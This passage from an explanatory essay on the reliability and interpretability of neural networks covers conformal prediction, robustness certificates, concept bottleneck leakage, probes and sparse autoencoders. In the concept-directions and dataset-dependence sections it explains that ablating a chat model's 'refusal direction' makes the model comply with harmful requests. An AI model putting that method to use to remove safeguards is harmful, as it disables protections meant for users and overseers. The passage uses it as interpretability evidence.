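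1. For each of the 99 cases, it computes a score equal to 1 minus the confidence the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model found the truth surprising.
2. It ranks the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold. The general rule is to take the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of cases and α is the error target. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
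3. For a new patient, it computes the same score for every possible diagnosis, as if each were the correct one, and keeps every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold.

Say the threshold is 0.65. A new patient's confidences are 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.38 for heart failure, 0.07 for cancer and 0.05 for no disease, so the scores are 0.50, 0.62, 0.93 and 0.95. The set contains pneumonia and heart failure. If another patient's confidence for pneumonia is 0.92, the set contains pneumonia alone. A longer set shows the doctor that the model can't narrow the case down. A set can also be empty, if every diagnosis scores above the threshold.

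The guarantee is that

P(the set contains the correct diagnosis) ≥ 1 − α

and the proof is short. Put the new patient's score for the correct diagnosis together with the 99 old ones. If the new patient comes from the same source as the others, her score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions, leaving ties aside. It is at or below the threshold exactly when it is among the 90 smallest of the 100, which has a probability of 90%.

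The proof holds for any network, as long as the 100 cases are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them was equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging population satisfy this condition.

Because the guarantee holds for any model, it does not measure how good the model is. A network with no medical knowledge can reach 90% by listing nearly every diagnosis. A useful model produces short sets, but the guarantee does not limit their length. The 90% is also an average over patients. If the sets contain the correct diagnosis for 855 of 900 common cases (95%) and 45 of 100 rare ones (45%), they still reach 90% overall. The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples as well. With only 99 calibration cases, the long-run figure for a particular hospital will typically be within about three percentage points of 90%, but it can be further off, so a careful hospital would collect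 more.

### Certificates of robustness

Conformal prediction gives guarantees that hold on average, whereas a certificate of robustness proves that a network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a particular one. Without such a proof, even a small change to the input can alter the answer. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera picture of a red traffic light that a network classifies as green after one pixel changes colour.

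Nobody can check every nearby input one by one, because there are too many. One family of methods instead works out the range that each unit in the network can reach. The small network from the start has the outputs 4 and −9 for the input (1, 0). Suppose each input number can move by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. Then the ranges are:

- z₁ and z₂: 0.8 to 1.2
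- z₃ = z₁ + 3z₂: 3.2 to 4.8
- z₄ = −z₁ + 2z₂: 0.4 to 1.6
- y₁ = z₃: 3.2 to 4.8
- y₂ = −2z₃ − z₄: −11.2 to −6.8

The lowest possible y₁ is above the highest possible y₂, so the first answer scores higher than the second for every input in the region, including untested ones.

These ranges are wider than they need to be. z₁ reaches 1.2 only when x₂ is 0.1, and z₂ reaches 1.2 only when x₂ is −0.1, so they can't both reach it at once. In a large network the excess width accumulates, and the method may fail to certify an answer that is stable. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe tighter versions that pass sloping lines through the network instead of fixed limits. Complete methods always determine whether an answer is stable, but they don't scale as well. Finding the exact distance at which an answer first changes, the maximal safe radius, is intractable, so researchers compute upper and lower bounds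 instead. Because certification takes a lot of computation, Kwiatkowska and Zhang recommend it for safety-critical or security-critical uses.

The maximal safe radius depends on the network's own answer, not the correct one. The small network, whose second answer can never score higher than its first, is an extreme case. If ties go to the first answer, its safe radius is infinite, but it is wrong about everyone who belongs in the second class. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's definition of local robustness does include the true label, which helps on test cases where that label is known. A new patient's true label is unknown, so the certificate can establish only that the network's answer is stable.

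The marker classifier could also pass, because faint noise on an X-ray doesn't erase the marker. Its answer may be provably stable at both hospitals, even though it is wrong half the time at the second. A change of scanner may also alter the image by far more than the certified distance.

### When the next hospital is different

Most of these methods assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set them up. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, reports that performance mostly degrades when the data come from a different distribution, and that networks tend to be overconfident, especially on unseen data. The confidence score is therefore likely to mislead a doctor on unfamiliar cases, when the doctor needs it most.

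Conformal prediction fails in the same way. Suppose the marker classifier is right on 90 of 99 calibration cases from the first hospital. The score is 0.1 whenever it is right and 0.9 whenever it is wrong, so the 90th smallest score is 0.1, and every set contains just the classifier's own answer. These sets contain the correct diagnosis 90% of the time at the first hospital, as guaranteed, but only 50% of the time at the second. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover the second hospital, because patients there aren't exchangeable with patients at the first. Selective prediction doesn't help either, because the classifier's confidence is 0.9 for every patient, so no cut-off can separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

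Actual losses in performance at new hospitals vary a great deal. When Zech and colleagues made the hospital's identity a stronger clue to illness, the drop in AUC from familiar hospitals to Indiana was more than twice as large as for their original network. In Indiana, the altered network ranked the healthy patient above the ill one in more than a third of pairs. The 2026 finding that a surgical model's safe zones moved with the instruments suggests that newer systems have the same weakness, though it doesn't show how much accuracy the model would lose at a new hospital.

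Grote turns this into an objection to London's comparison with drugs. If a drug trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, its results often carry over to ordinary practice, although philosophers dispute how far. A network's performance can drop at another hospital in the same city. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease had beaten specialists during development, but it couldn't grade many of the images taken at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A pill's ingredients stay the same from one hospital to the next, but a network's input depends on the camera, the room and the person taking the picture. The Thai case also shows a risk of selective prediction, because a model that declines to grade bad images may keep its error rate low but give too few patients an answer to be of much use.

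One response is to warn the user when an input looks unfamiliar. Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, argues that neural networks mostly interpolate between their training examples and cannot extrapolate beyond them, so they should have a "warning light" for inputs outside that range. Houben and colleagues describe several ways to build one. Developers can adjust the network's confidence scores after training, train the network to give low confidence on unfamiliar inputs, or train a second network to reconstruct normal images and flag those it reconstructs badly.

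Such a light would have come on for a badly lit eye scan. It would probably have stayed off in the invented pneumonia case, where half of all images carry the marker at both hospitals. The images can look alike even though the marker goes with the illness more often at one hospital than at the other, and nobody can see that difference without knowing which patients are ill.

### External validation and monitoring

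The defenders would check the network's predictions against which patients are actually ill and count the errors. External validation tests a finished model on data from places that contributed nothing to its development. The Indiana test was an external validation, and it exposed the pneumonia network's weakness without explaining any of its predictions. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability depends partly on where a system is used. They point out that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatment, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

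London proposes approving a model for stated uses, as regulators approve a drug for stated conditions, and discouraging other uses. Developers would test the model on several datasets, look for conditions in which it fails, and compare it with usual care in trials that measure patient outcomes. Hospitals would keep auditing it afterwards. Researchers who favour explanations also want much of this. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare*, an editorial, calls for external and prospective validation with attention to subgroups. It treats accurate prediction, faithful explanation and benefit to patients as separate properties, each needing its own evidence.

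Monitoring catches large failures quickly. If the marker classifier is really 90% accurate, the chance that it gets 12 or fewer of 20 patients right is less than one in 2,000. At the second hospital it would get about 10 right, so a few weeks of confirmed diagnoses might be enough for the hospital to stop using it. Detecting a smaller decline, such as a fall from 92% to 89%, would typically take several hundred confirmed cases. Somebody also has to confirm the diagnoses independently, which is least likely where doctors have come to depend on the model.

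Rare disasters are even harder to rule out by testing. If a model makes no errors in 300 test cases, we can claim with 95% confidence only that its error rate is below about 1%, because a model with a 1% error rate would have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 300 cases (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Claiming an error rate below one in 1,000 with the same confidence takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and these have to come from the conditions in which people will use the model.

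The asthma rule is a hard case for this position, because external validation would not reveal the danger wherever asthmatic patients go straight to intensive care. London replies that the model could still help find patients who need more care than they now get. The mistake would be to use it to decide whom to send home, because nobody had validated it for that task.

His proposed trials would test that use directly, by comparing patients whose admission depended on the model with patients who received usual care. At the hypothetical death rates used earlier, if 40 asthmatic patients were sent home, about 10 would die instead of 2. The trial would therefore reveal the fault only after about eight extra deaths, whereas the doctors who read the rule in the 1990s saw the danger before anyone was sent home.

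## The case for models built to be readable

The doctors who caught the asthma rule could read it because it came from a model made of rules. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that decisions about health or liberty should use models whose workings people can follow directly. She objects to the common practice of training an opaque model and then building a second model to explain it.

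Her main example comes from American courts. COMPAS is a commercial score that judges use when deciding on bail and parole. It draws on more than 130 pieces of information, and its formula is a trade secret. Rudin sets it against a model that fits in four lines:

- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
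- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- In all other cases, predict no arrest.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules had a similar rate of correct alarms to COMPAS and a similar rate of false alarms.

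A judge who reads the rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is, and can take that into account herself. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A short model also gives staff fewer chances to make typing errors. If they have a 1% chance of mistyping each of 130 answers, only about 27% of forms will be free of errors (0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.27).

This is good evidence against buying COMPAS, but we can learn little from it about neural networks. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be readable if its owner published it.

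### Must an explanation be wrong?

Rudin's central argument is that a separate explanation can't match an opaque model perfectly, because if it did, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and a user who can't tell which cases those are has no reason to trust either the explanation or the model.

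The argument works against a second model meant to reproduce the first one's answers, but not against an explanation that claims less. For example, "The network changes its answer when the marker is cropped out" can be true of one patient's image, even though nobody could use it to diagnose another patient.

An explanation can even be exact within limits. In the small network from the start, all four internal units are positive for inputs near (1, 0), so σ changes nothing and the outputs are exactly

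y₁ = 4x₁ − 2x₂, y₂ = −9x₁ + 7x₂

At (1, 0) these formulas give 4 and −9, as before. At (0, 1) the first formula gives −2, but the network's y₁ is 1, because σ has replaced a negative value with zero. The formulas are perfectly faithful near (1, 0) and mislead only someone who uses them outside the region where they hold, but that limit means they can't replace the network.

Agreement between the two models is also a poor test of faithfulness, because the second model could match the first every time and still misidentify the reasons for its outputs. In another of Rudin's examples, the news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race contributed to it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

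So I think her conclusion is too strong, but she is right that anyone who explains an opaque model has extra work to do. They have to show that the explanation matches the model, and for which inputs. Nobody has to show this for the four lines above, because they are the model.

### Concept bottleneck models

Rules about age and prior offences are readable because each item of data already means something. A single pixel doesn't. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore trained networks to turn an image into named concepts and to compute the answer from those alone:

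ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

Here x is the image, ĉ is the list of predicted concept scores, and ŷ is the answer. The second stage, f, never receives the image.

Suppose a model grades arthritis in a knee from 0 to 3 using two concepts, each also scored from 0 to 3. It calculates the grade as 0.6 × narrowing of the joint + 0.4 × bone spurs. The first stage gives both concepts a 2, so the grade is 2. A radiologist sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image and changes that score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.2. She has learned how much the spur mattered and corrected the answer without retraining the model.

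Developers need training images labelled with both the concepts and the right answer. They can train the two stages separately, or train them together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

A large λ keeps the concept scores close to their labels. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network whose middle-layer units are named after concepts but no longer trained to represent them.

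Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten concepts that radiologists use, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 attributes such as wing colour. The X-ray figures below are root mean square errors on a grade from 0 to 3. Root mean square error measures the typical size of an error, giving large errors extra weight.

| Model | X-ray grade error | Birds misidentified |
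|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on predicted concepts | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on true concepts | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The bottleneck did not increase error on X-rays, but it increased error on birds by between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points. Correcting two concepts per X-ray then cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues simulated these corrections rather than having a radiologist work with the model. They replaced the model's concept values with recorded ones, most of them from a single radiologist's reading. The bird models needed corrections to several groups of attributes before they improved much, and that test assumed experts who never misjudge an attribute.

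Corrections can also fail. When Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray model with λ at 0.01, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its answers slightly worse. The model's concept scores no longer measured quite what their names suggested.

The bottleneck gave some protection against shortcuts. Koh and colleagues pasted images of each bird species onto its own type of background for training and switched the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of the birds, and the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the bottleneck had seen each attribute against many backgrounds and was less likely to associate it with a particular one. An error rate of 48.2% is still very high, and Koh and colleagues don't expect every set of concepts to help.

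### Leakage

Imagine a bottleneck version of the pneumonia classifier with a single concept, clouding in the lungs. It scores clouded images 0.93 if they carry the scanner marker and 0.91 if they don't. A doctor reads both scores as "clouded", but the second stage can use the small difference to detect the marker. Researchers call this leakage, meaning that concept scores carry information beyond their names. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

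I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

where H is uncertainty about the right answer y. The formula gives the amount by which the predicted scores ĉ reduce that uncertainty for someone who already knows the true concepts c. If nothing leaks, the result is zero.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) produced leakage with two concepts that should have been useless. They trained a network to score whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using images that contained no 4s or 5s. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two scores. The correct answer for both concepts was "no" for every image, so the second network should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores helped because a score between 0 and 1 depends on how far an image lies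 from the first network's dividing line between "4" and "not 4", and this distance differs from digit to digit.

In another test, the model had to say whether at least two of three random numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of the numbers. Knowing the true signs of those two settles the answer when they match and leaves a guess when they don't, which gives an AUC of 0.875. The bottleneck model reached 0.999 because its two scores also encoded the sign of the third number.

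*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out that leakage is hard to notice because it doesn't lower accuracy. Even accurate concepts can leak. So a concept bottleneck can rely on a shortcut but label it as a legitimate concept, and a doctor who reads the concept list may trust the model more than she would trust an opaque network.

### Attempts to stop or tame it

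Mahinpei and colleagues trained the stages separately in the digit experiment, and that was not enough. They also tried adding a spare unit to hold the missing concept, but the unit didn't reliably learn it. Forcing the concepts to be uncorrelated failed too, since two uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other.

A more drastic remedy is to round every score to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this brought accuracy on tasks with uninformative concepts back to about 50%, the level expected from such concepts. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together still reveal a lot about an image. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the scores with a written caption and trains a separate text classifier on it. The classifier never receives the pixels and can't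 influence how the captions are written.

Rounding can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, and it usually is. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is then worth having. With only 22 bird attributes, a bottleneck designed to prevent leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. A model with 500 additional unnamed units reached 73.3%. Its answers still improved when someone corrected its concepts, because it had been trained to answer correctly after its concept scores were replaced with the true values. Without such training, some leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

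Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily for each species. The leaky model and the strict one shared 4.31 of the five on average, about as many as two strict models trained from different random starts (4.45). This suggests that both use the named concepts in similar ways. The comparison doesn't show what the 500 unnamed units carry, and in a hospital one of them could carry the scanner marker. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that worries about shortcuts are legitimate, but responds that all neural networks have this problem. That is true, but a hospital that chose a readable model to avoid shortcuts would still have the problem.

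A low leakage score doesn't by itself show that a model bases its answers on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports scores for four designs, and the one that scored almost zero did so because it predicted its answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

### What readability costs

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, and she criticises DARPA's graph of the trade-off because it isn't based on data. Her case is strong for tables of meaningful items, such as age or income. When she worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, different algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same data, while interpreting the results and then fixing the data brought much larger gains. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers told entrants to build an opaque model and explain it, but readable models did just as well. Both examples come from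 her own work, which is a reason for some caution. In the 1990s pneumonia project, neural networks clearly beat logistic regression, though the 2015 readable model reached an AUC similar to that of the networks.

Her general reason is that a finite set of data usually allows many different models with nearly the best accuracy, and if there are enough of them, at least one is probably readable. D'Amour and colleagues see the same abundance of models as a danger because many of them fail in other settings, and both views can be right. However, a readable model with nearly the best accuracy isn't guaranteed to exist, and finding one can be a very hard computing problem.

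Readable models are harder to build for images. Rudin describes prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures and add up the similarities. She reports that they are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A user can see that the model matched a bird's head to one in a training picture, but not whether it matched them on colour, shape or lighting, because an ordinary network computes the similarity.

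The results suggest that how much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses depends mainly on the concepts. Koh and colleagues' bottleneck lost none when grading arthritis, where it used the same features radiologists look at. Bird attributes leave out more of the relevant information. Espinosa Zarlenga notes that models built on automatically discovered concepts still tend to be less accurate than opaque networks.

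Rudin proposes banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists. She also proposes a milder rule, which would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. The milder rule seems hard to object to, because it would replace a general argument about the trade-off between accuracy and readability with a measurement for each case.

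### Language models

For text, the first obstacle is obtaining labelled concepts. Expert labels are expensive, and Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, warn that methods that get labels from a language model tend to ignore how uncertain those labels are. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) uses adjectives as the concepts for recognising hate speech, because a language model can judge how well an adjective fits a text and a person can check that judgement. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) reports the same accuracy as an opaque counterpart on text classification and extends the method to text generation.

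Some newer designs don't use concepts named in advance. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets the network learn its own concept dimensions at several layers. Someone then has to work out what each dimension means, the task a concept bottleneck was supposed to avoid.

The most ambitious attempt to build a readable model is Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters from Guide Labs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automatic annotator labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with more than 33,000 concepts. The model's score for each possible next token is an exact sum of contributions from named concepts and an unnamed remainder. If "pneumonia" scores 5, for example, 3 might come from the concept of lung disease and 2 from the remainder.

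That sum is faithful by construction only for the last step. A large ordinary network still computes how strongly each concept applies, and the unnamed remainder could carry a shortcut, as Espinosa Zarlenga's extra units could.

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow as computation increased. These are the developer's own measurements. They make it more plausible that a much larger model could be built this way, but the largest that Madsen and colleagues have demonstrated has 8 billion parameters.

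Most people who have to judge a large model can't have it retrained with concepts. *Concept Layers* (2025) describes how to insert concepts into an existing language model, but this changes the model and requires access to its internals. The alternative is to look for concepts in a network that wasn't trained to contain them. Koh and colleagues found that this predicted the concepts less accurately on the knee X-rays, with an average error of 0.68 compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck model.

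## Can we tell what a network has learned?

Koh and colleagues looked for arthritis concepts inside an ordinary network by training a probe, a small classifier, on its activations. Concept directions and sparse autoencoders are two other common ways to find out what information a network holds. With any of these methods, researchers might discover that a pneumonia network has information about a scanner marker, but they would need further tests to find out whether the marker affects the network's answers.

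### Probes

To build a probe, researchers run labelled inputs through the network, record the activations at one layer, and train a classifier to predict the labels from them. The network's own weights don't change. The label can be anything people can mark on examples, even whether the network's answer was wrong. The usual kind, a linear probe, computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of learned multipliers and b is a learned constant. The product w·a multiplies each activation by its multiplier and adds up the results. The output p is the estimated probability that the label is "yes". If the probe does well on inputs it didn't train on, the activations contain information about the label that a simple formula can extract.

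A network can contain information that doesn't affect its answer. In the small network introduced at the start, z₂ = σ(x₁ − x₂) is positive exactly when x₁ is larger than x₂. A probe on z₂ can therefore detect this perfectly, even though the network gives everyone the same answer.

Probes can find some of this information even in a network that has learned nothing. In 2018 Zhang and Bowman trained probes on language networks whose weights were still random. Given plenty of labelled examples, the probes identified grammatical properties very well, but the effect disappeared with fewer examples. So a high probe score is evidence of what a network learned only if it is higher than the score for an untrained network.

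A probe also learns from its own examples, and a flexible probe can learn a lot. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give every word a random label, so that "doctor" might always be a 3 and "cat" always a 17, and train the probe to predict these labels. The language model can't have learned labels that the researchers made up, so a probe that succeeds must have memorised them. Hewitt and Liang then calculate

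selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 92%, while a small linear probe scores 96% and 70%. The large probe is slightly more accurate on parts of speech, but its selectivity, the difference between its two scores, is 5 points, and the small probe's is 26. The small probe's accuracy is therefore better evidence that the part-of-speech information came from the language model.

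Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes had low selectivity on ELMo, a language model from 2018. Measuring selectivity also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers. Probes on the first layer identified parts of speech slightly more accurately, but probes on the second layer were much more selective.

### Removing information

A control task can't show whether the network uses the information. To find that out, researchers need a causal intervention, which means changing an activation to see how the output changes. If we set z₂ to zero in the small network for the input (1, 0), the outputs change from 4 and −9 to 1 and −2. The first output is still larger, so the information affects the outputs but not the answer.

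In a large network, information is usually spread over many units, so researchers remove a direction instead of a unit. If v is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

a′ = a − (a·v)v

For example, if a is (3, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), then a·v is 2.6 and a′ is (1.44, −1.08). The new activations have no component along v, because a′·v is zero.

Elazar and co-authors built a test on this operation in *Amnesic Probing* (2021). They train a linear probe, remove the direction it uses, train another probe on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing. They then run the rest of the network and check whether its behaviour changes. Because any removal can do damage, they compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. In the language model they tested, how well a probe could identify a property didn't predict how much the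 model relied on it to fill in missing words.

This test can still identify the wrong information. In the invented pneumonia case, suppose a network detects clouding in the lungs but has no information about the marker. If every ill patient has clouding and no healthy patient does, a probe at the first hospital could use the clouding to predict the marker correctly for 90% of patients. Removing that "marker" direction would remove the network's information about clouding, and its diagnoses would get worse, as if it had relied on the marker. At the second hospital, where the marker and the illness are unrelated, the probe would be right only half the time. Researchers who want to test for the marker should therefore train their probe on data like the second hospital's.

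### Concept directions

People can also define a concept by examples and then ask whether it influences a particular class. Kim and co-authors introduced a method for this in 2018, called testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV. To find out whether stripes matter to a classifier's "zebra" answer, they collect pictures of striped things and random pictures, and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations. The direction v that points towards the striped pictures is the concept direction. For each zebra picture x, they calculate

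S(x) = ∇h(a)·v

where a is the picture's activations, h is the network's score for "zebra" as a function of those activations, and ∇h lists how fast the score rises with each one. If S(x) is positive, a small step in the stripes direction raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the fraction of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive, so it is 0.8 if 80 out of 100 are. The researchers repeat the procedure with different sets of random pictures and discard concepts whose scores could be due to chance.

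A high TCAV score is evidence that the class score is sensitive to this direction, but the answer may not be. In the small network, a step in the z₂ direction raises the first output for every input that gives a positive first output, so "x₁ is larger than x₂" would get a perfect TCAV score. The direction may also stand for something other than stripes. If most of the striped pictures were taken outdoors, it could partly stand for "outdoors".

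Researchers can also define a direction for a chat model's refusals by taking the model's average activations on harmful instructions and subtracting its average activations on harmless ones. Removing this "refusal direction" throughout the model can make it comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. This change in behaviour is much better evidence than a probe score that the model uses the direction.

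### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and concept directions find only what somebody thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to produce the list of concepts themselves. They are based on the idea that a network has more concepts than units and represents each one as a direction, with only a few active at once. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses the standard equations, which for activations a are

f = σ(W₁a + b₁), â = W₂f + b₂

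The first equation, the encoder, turns the activations into a longer list of features f. The second, the decoder, uses the features to rebuild the activations as â. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to keep the rebuilding error low while few features are active. A common way to do this is to minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

A larger λ penalizes active features more heavily. Training uses no labels, so someone has to name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Researchers often have a language model write the names, then test whether the names predict where the features are active.

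A well-named feature is evidence that a direction helps reconstruct the network's activations and is active in a certain kind of text. It doesn't show that the network uses that direction. To test this, researchers have to remove the feature and check whether the network's behaviour changes, as they would for a probe.

A feature's name may not even reflect anything the network learned. In 2025 Heap and co-authors trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were still random. The features scored about as easy to interpret as features from trained models on an automatic test. Words that occur together in text can still produce similar activations in a random network, so an autoencoder can find recognisable patterns there. A sensible-sounding list of features is therefore weak evidence about learned knowledge unless it scores better than one from an untrained model.

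### "Doctor" or "male"

Removing a feature can show that the network uses it without showing what it means. In Lee and colleagues' translation example, switching off the internal unit removes the masculine form "el doctor" whether the unit stands for "doctor" or for "male". The two readings predict different translations for people unlike those in the training data, where every doctor is a man and every man a doctor:

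| Person in the sentence | If the unit means "doctor" | If the unit means "male" |
|---|---|---|
| A woman who is a doctor | Masculine | Feminine |
| A man who is a nurse | Feminine | Masculine |

If the unit means "doctor", the network gets both people wrong. If it means "male", both translations are right.

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, no method that only rebuilds activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together, unless it makes further assumptions. Suppose a network represents "doctor" as (1, 0) and "male" as (0, 1), and the two always occur together, giving the activations (1, 1). An autoencoder could rebuild these with two features of strength 1, for a total of 2, or with one feature in the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) of strength 1.41. Both rebuild the activations almost exactly,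 but the autoencoder is penalised for total feature strength, so it would use the single feature and merge two concepts that the network represents separately.

Lee and colleagues describe two further problems with proposed features. Changing a feature often affects several behaviours, which leaves its role unclear. The same change may also work on one input and fail on a similar one.

### Different features from the same data

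If an autoencoder recovered the network's true list of concepts, a second autoencoder trained on the same activations should recover the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, measuring similarity by the cosine between two directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine with its partner was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder.

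For Pythia 160M, a small language model, 42% of features were shared, compared with 30% for the larger Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose then trained nine autoencoders on Pythia and found that about 35% of the features in any one of them had no match in the other eight. Many of these unmatched features were hard to interpret, but some were clear. One was active on definite articles and other words common in formal and legal language, while the closest feature in another autoencoder was active on punctuation and short connecting words.

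The amount of overlap depends partly on the autoencoder's design. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap, using fewer features and an older design that penalises active features in the way shown above. Paulo and Belrose confirmed that this design gives more stable results than a newer one that keeps only a fixed number of features active. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger autoencoders reduced it. So instability isn't inevitable, but it tends to get worse when researchers enlarge the list of features to try to complete it.

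Two different lists of features could both be accurate, much as a country can be divided by county or by river basin. Paulo and Belrose favour this view and treat features as one useful way of dividing up the activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) support it in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where they trained a second autoencoder on the features of an existing one. A feature for "Einstein" split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If features can be split like this, we can't find out how many things a network has learned by counting them.

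However, autoencoders do fail to find some features. Researchers can test for this only with data whose true features they know, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses artificial data. Three of the four leading designs it tests recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct most of its input using mostly the wrong features. Autoencoders may recover more or fewer of the true features in real activations, but nobody can calculate that percentage because nobody knows what the true features are.

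What an autoencoder learns also depends on the text used to train it. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane and co-authors, 2024) compares two autoencoders for the same small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one trained on web text and the other on chat conversations. The researchers already had the model's refusal direction from the subtraction method, so they could check how well each autoencoder captured it. A single feature from the chat autoencoder captured it better than 32 features from the web autoencoder combined. On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat feature also prevented refusals slightly better than removing the refusal direction itself. Lee and colleagues cite this experiment as a case of a refusal feature that failed to carry over from chat to web text, but it compares autoencoders trained on different text.

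The model had a direction that controlled refusals, but the autoencoder trained on web text largely failed to capture it. Kissane and co-authors suggest that harmful instructions are rare in web text, so using one of that autoencoder's roughly 32,000 features for them would have brought little benefit. They trained only one autoencoder on each kind of text, so random starting weights may explain part of the difference. Still, someone worried about a specific behaviour is more likely to find its feature if she trains the autoencoder on text in which that behaviour is common.

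### Comparisons with simpler probes

If an autoencoder's features match the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to build a classifier for a known concept, especially from few examples. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. They ran the texts through Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, and trained probes on the autoencoder features that differed most between "yes" and "no" texts. They compared these probes with ordinary methods, including linear probes, applied directly to the model's activations.

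To keep the comparison fair, the researchers imagined a practitioner who tries several methods on a validation set and uses the best one on new cases. If autoencoder probes are ever the best choice, adding them to her options should improve her results. She would have picked them for 14 of the 113 tasks, but her average AUC on new cases fell slightly. Adding the probes also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce, when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong.

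The result under distribution shift matters more for safety. Kantamneni and colleagues changed the test texts for eight tasks, for instance by altering their language or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. The autoencoder probes often did worse than a plain linear probe. One autoencoder probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", used eight features. The most relevant was active on mentions of living rooms, but another was active on objects and materials related to scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on the altered texts by 0.024. The features' names helped the researchers find a fault in the probe, though they could get similar insights from simpler methods.

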